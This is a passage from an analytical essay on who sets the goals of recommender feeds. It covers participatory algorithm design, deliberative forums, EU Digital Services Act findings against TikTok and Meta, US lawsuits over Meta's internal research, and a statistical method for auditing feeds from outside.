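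*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a way of deciding which organisation gets each donation at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food to local organisations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves time, but a pantry further away may need it more. Participants compared pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. Software used each person's answers to model their preferences. Participants could also write their own rules and then choose whether the rules or the model represented them better.

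For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings by awarding points for each position. Participants had also been asked how much each group's votes should count. On average they gave the charity's staff 46 per cent, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Suppose everyone in a group has the same preferences, and a first place earns two points and a second place one:

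| Group | Weight | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0.46 | Pantry | School | Shelter |
| Recipient organisations | 0.24 | School | Pantry | Shelter |
| Volunteers | 0.19 | Shelter | School | Pantry |
| Donors | 0.11 | Shelter | School | Pantry |

The school scores 1.24, the pantry 1.16 and the shelter 0.60. The school wins because nobody put it last, even though only a quarter of the weighted votes put it first.

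Tests on past donations suggested that the algorithm would send food to needier places without making volunteers drive further. Participants also felt that their models represented them. But the system only recommended recipients, and the charity's staff still made the final choice. The problem was also far easier than choosing a goal for a feed, because the charity had a few identifiable groups, all of which wanted people to get food.

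In 2009, Facebook promised that user votes on changes to its policies would be binding if more than 30 per cent of users took part. In December 2012, 668,872 people voted on a set of changes that included abolishing the votes, and 88 per cent opposed the changes. Facebook had over a billion users, so a binding result required about 300 million votes. It treated the result as advisory and went ahead. No company could expect a third of its users to read a policy document, so the promise never constrained Facebook in practice.

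A random sample avoids the turnout problem. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held online discussions with more than 6,000 people from 32 countries about bullying in private virtual spaces. Participants read briefing material, questioned experts and answered surveys before and after. They broadly favoured firmer action where bullying was repeated. In 2023, a second forum asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about chatbots. Most thought a chatbot could use a person's past conversations to improve its answers, provided the person knew.

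Meta chose the subjects for both forums and was not bound by their advice. It did not ask either forum whether its feeds should rank posts by engagement. The samples were also small within each country. Six thousand people in 32 countries is around 200 in each, so even a perfectly random sample would estimate opinion in one country only to within about 7 percentage points.

In 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and the AI company Anthropic trained a research model using a document based on the most widely supported ones. The public therefore influenced the model's objective, but Anthropic decided how to edit the principles and whether to use the result in a product.

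A company could make such a process binding without handing over its code. For example, it might promise to adopt any metric that two thirds of a random sample chose from a list, unless it published its reasons for refusing. Participants would still need outside help to judge the options, because the company would know much more about what each metric would reward.

### What European law requires

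The EU's Digital Services Act lets companies choose their own goals but holds the largest platforms responsible for the effects. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These platforms must assess "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being. They must do so every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also consider how their recommender systems contribute to each risk, then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce it.

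The first duty is to monitor, which makes what Stray's weak claim recommends compulsory for these platforms. The second is to manage, by acting on serious problems. Because the law doesn't specify a metric, it is harder to game than a fixed threshold, but a company can choose measures that make its product look safe.

Independent auditors must check the platform's compliance every year. The platform chooses and pays them, so they have some reason not to offend it, though the law sets conditions on their independence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

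Researchers can also apply for data that platforms don't publish. They have to show that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need it to study systemic risks or ways to reduce them. A national regulator decides whether to approve the request, and the platform can ask for changes if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create a security problem. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025 and include product test results among the data that researchers might request. If regulators approve such requests, outsiders could see the failed tests as well as the successful ones, as DellaVigna and Linos did with government nudges.

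Access depends on enforcement, however. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted to use data that was already public.

### The cases against TikTok and Meta

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law, objecting to its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission alleged that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok surely had those figures, so the complaint was more about what the company chose to count as a risk than about missing data. The Commission also thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss.

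TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA*).

The Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook on 10 July. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) said that Meta had not adequately considered how optimising formats such as short videos could lead to excessive use. The Commission suggested that Meta disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta disputes the allegations. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argued that the findings had a contestable legal basis and were better understood as strategic and symbolic.

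On 6 November, the Commission turned to the videos that TikTok's feed selects. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which people who watch videos about sadness or body image are shown more and more of them. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains that, in the Commission's view, the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to such requests. Suppose each diet video that someone finishes adds one point to that subject's score, and each press of the button removes five. If a teenager finishes 30 of these videos and presses the button twice, the score will still be 20, and the feed will keep showing them.

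The Commission suggested that TikTok give users' stated preferences more weight, make controls easier to find, test the algorithm regularly and stop using viewing time as a signal, which many feeds have depended on for a decade. The Commission has not yet ordered TikTok to stop using viewing time, and NDTV Profit describes this as something TikTok would "potentially" do. TikTok replied that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it already gave users direct control, according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The company can respond in full before the Commission makes a final decision.

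Meta settled a different part of its dispute with the Commission on 30 November. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that Meta must let users reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of 11 to 20. The Commission can check this in a minute. Checking whether a recommender had become less engagement-oriented would be much harder, since a company could lower one of its weights and raise another. The case about addictive design was still open on 1 December, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

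### What American lawsuits disclosed

Lawsuits in the United States have revealed internal research that companies had kept private. A November 2025 filing by lawyers for school districts described Project Mercury, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook. After a week, these people felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others, according to an internal document quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The lawyers alleged that Meta then stopped the work, withheld the results and told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One employee reportedly worried that withholding the results would look like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

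Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study had failed as an experiment, LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) reports. He described it as a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome people's expectations, and said it found only that those who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

His objection is serious. Nobody can quit Facebook without noticing, so researchers can't give half the participants a placebo. The same problem affects Allcott and colleagues' experiment, which also found slightly higher well-being among people who left. But participants' expectations can't fully explain why a company would stop studying the question. Facebook could change its ranking or reduce notifications for a random group without telling them, then survey everyone. Its 2018 survey did this for one ranking and found no difference in general well-being. The survey tested only the ranking,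 so its result is compatible with higher well-being among people who left the platform altogether. A study of people who left Facebook wouldn't necessarily have answered Congress's question about teenage girls.

More documents became public when a coalition of states took Meta to trial in August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that internal research had found that young users had harmful experiences much more often than the company disclosed. The states questioned the head of Instagram about "Take a Break", a feature he had promoted publicly. An internal document showed that 1.8 per cent of teenagers used it, according to the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*.

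After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, by researchers who believe that social media harms adolescents on a large scale, catalogues 31 internal Meta studies from leaks and lawsuits. Readers can use it to examine research that Meta never published, but it isn't a fair sample of everything the company found, because whistleblowers and lawyers look for evidence of harm.

The trial ended in its second week without a decision on the allegations. Meta, which denies them, agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, and the judge approved the settlement the same day. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) quotes a law professor who called the sum "hardly a body blow" for a company that had made about $16 billion in the previous quarter. Other cases continue. DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* reports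 damages of $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google in a Los Angeles case, and New Mexico judgments totalling more than $900 million. Meta is challenging both results.

Under Meta's settlement with the California Attorney General, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. They can also choose a feed that isn't personalised. The Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also lists a requirement that Meta respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. England's four-hour target for emergency departments was similar. Meta could meet its target by sending quick, useless replies, or while leaving the most difficult 10 per cent of reports for days.

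An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies with its settlement. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* explains that the auditor can see raw data, internal documents and communications, and reports to a committee of up to six attorney general offices. Few outsiders have had such access to a platform. But the auditor checks the agreed measures, and Meta could enforce every time limit without making teenagers any happier. The audits also end after the fifth final report, while most of Meta's obligations last ten years.

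Lawsuits can also discourage research. If a company's own studies become the best evidence against it, its lawyers have a reason to advise against doing more. A company that never surveys its users will have fewer embarrassing documents to hand over. Legal duties to assess risks can offset this incentive by making it an offence not to measure them. Courts could also treat a company more leniently if it found a problem, published the evidence and tried to fix it.

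### An audit from outside

An auditor can sometimes check an algorithm without seeing the company's code. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2021) proposed a statistical test for rules of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for these two users". For example, a regulator might require a platform to show supporters of both parties similar information about how to vote. The auditor picks two accounts that differ only in the relevant respect and compares their feeds.

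Two feeds will never be identical, so the auditor has to decide how much difference to allow. Cen and Shah imagine a reader who draws conclusions from a feed as efficiently as statistics permits. If even this reader would not reach clearly different conclusions from the two feeds, the platform passes. In a simple case, each post either supports a policy or doesn't, and the platform fails if

(*p* − *q*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)) ≥ (2/*m*) × 3.84

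Here *p* and *q* are the shares of supportive posts in the two feeds, and *m* is the number of posts the auditor collects from each. The figure of 3.84 limits the chance of wrongly failing a platform to about 5 per cent.

Suppose the auditor collects 200 posts from each feed, so the right-hand side is 0.038. If 50 per cent of posts in the first feed support the policy and 54 per cent in the second do, the left-hand side is 0.04² / 0.25 = 0.006, and the platform passes. If 62 per cent of posts in the second feed support it, the left-hand side is 0.058 and the platform fails. With 2,000 posts from each feed, a gap of about 3 percentage points would make the platform fail.

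Cen and Shah also showed that, under some conditions, a platform can pass this kind of audit with little loss to its own objective. A varied pool of posts helps, because the platform can keep posts on the regulated subject balanced while still personalising everything else. For example, a sports fan and a gardener can see the same mix of posts about a tax while each still gets posts about their own hobby.

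The test assumes that posts in a feed are independent draws, although real feeds often contain several posts about the same event. A company might also recognise the auditor's accounts and treat them differently, much as some ambulance services "corrected" their response times. Somebody also has to choose which users to compare and in what respect. To test for a rabbit hole, an auditor could compare an account that had lingered on 30 videos about dieting with one that hadn't. Some difference between their feeds would be legitimate, since the first user may like cooking. The statistics can't determine how large a difference is acceptable or whether anyone was harmed.

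### Speech and substitute targets

Critics fear that a regulator with power over feeds will use it to control what people say. An official who can demand less "risk to civic discourse" might press platforms to hide the government's opponents. In 2025, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the EU of using the Digital Services Act to censor speech worldwide. The European Commission says the law doesn't tell platforms which lawful opinions to remove.

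The danger varies with what the regulator asks for. Autoplay works the same way whatever opinion a video expresses, so turning it off by default doesn't favour any party. Acting on the rabbit-hole findings is closer to regulating speech, because they concern particular subjects. If TikTok responds by showing fewer videos about eating disorders, it may hide recovered people's advice as well as videos that make the illness worse. Giving more weight to the "not interested" button would carry less risk, because each user would decide what to see less of.

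In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to include and how to arrange them can be protected speech, and that a government may not override them to improve the balance of opinion. But the majority did not decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A platform that ranks posts for civility, according to its own standards, may therefore have stronger protection than one that maximises clicks. If so, American governments would find it easier to restrict purely engagement-based feeds than to tell platforms what to replace them with. Requiring companies to publish measurements would interfere less with either kind of feed, though they could still object to being forced to speak.

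Oversight may also replace one poor target with another. If TikTok stopped using viewing time, its algorithm would have to depend more on likes, comments, shares and what users say they want. YouTube had found clicks a worse guide than viewing time, and Facebook had found comments misleading. People use "not interested" buttons too rarely to provide much information about most videos. The Commission may be right that using viewing time to rank videos harms vulnerable users, but a feed that doesn't use it may not be better for them.

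A randomised test could help settle this before all of Europe gets a new feed. TikTok could remove viewing time from the ranking for a random group of users, or for whole countries if it wanted to see how creators responded. TikTok would still run the test, but the Commission and independent researchers could choose the outcomes in advance, such as sleep, regret and repeated exposure to videos about self-harm, so that TikTok would no longer decide alone what counted as success. They could also check the results separately for users with eating disorders.
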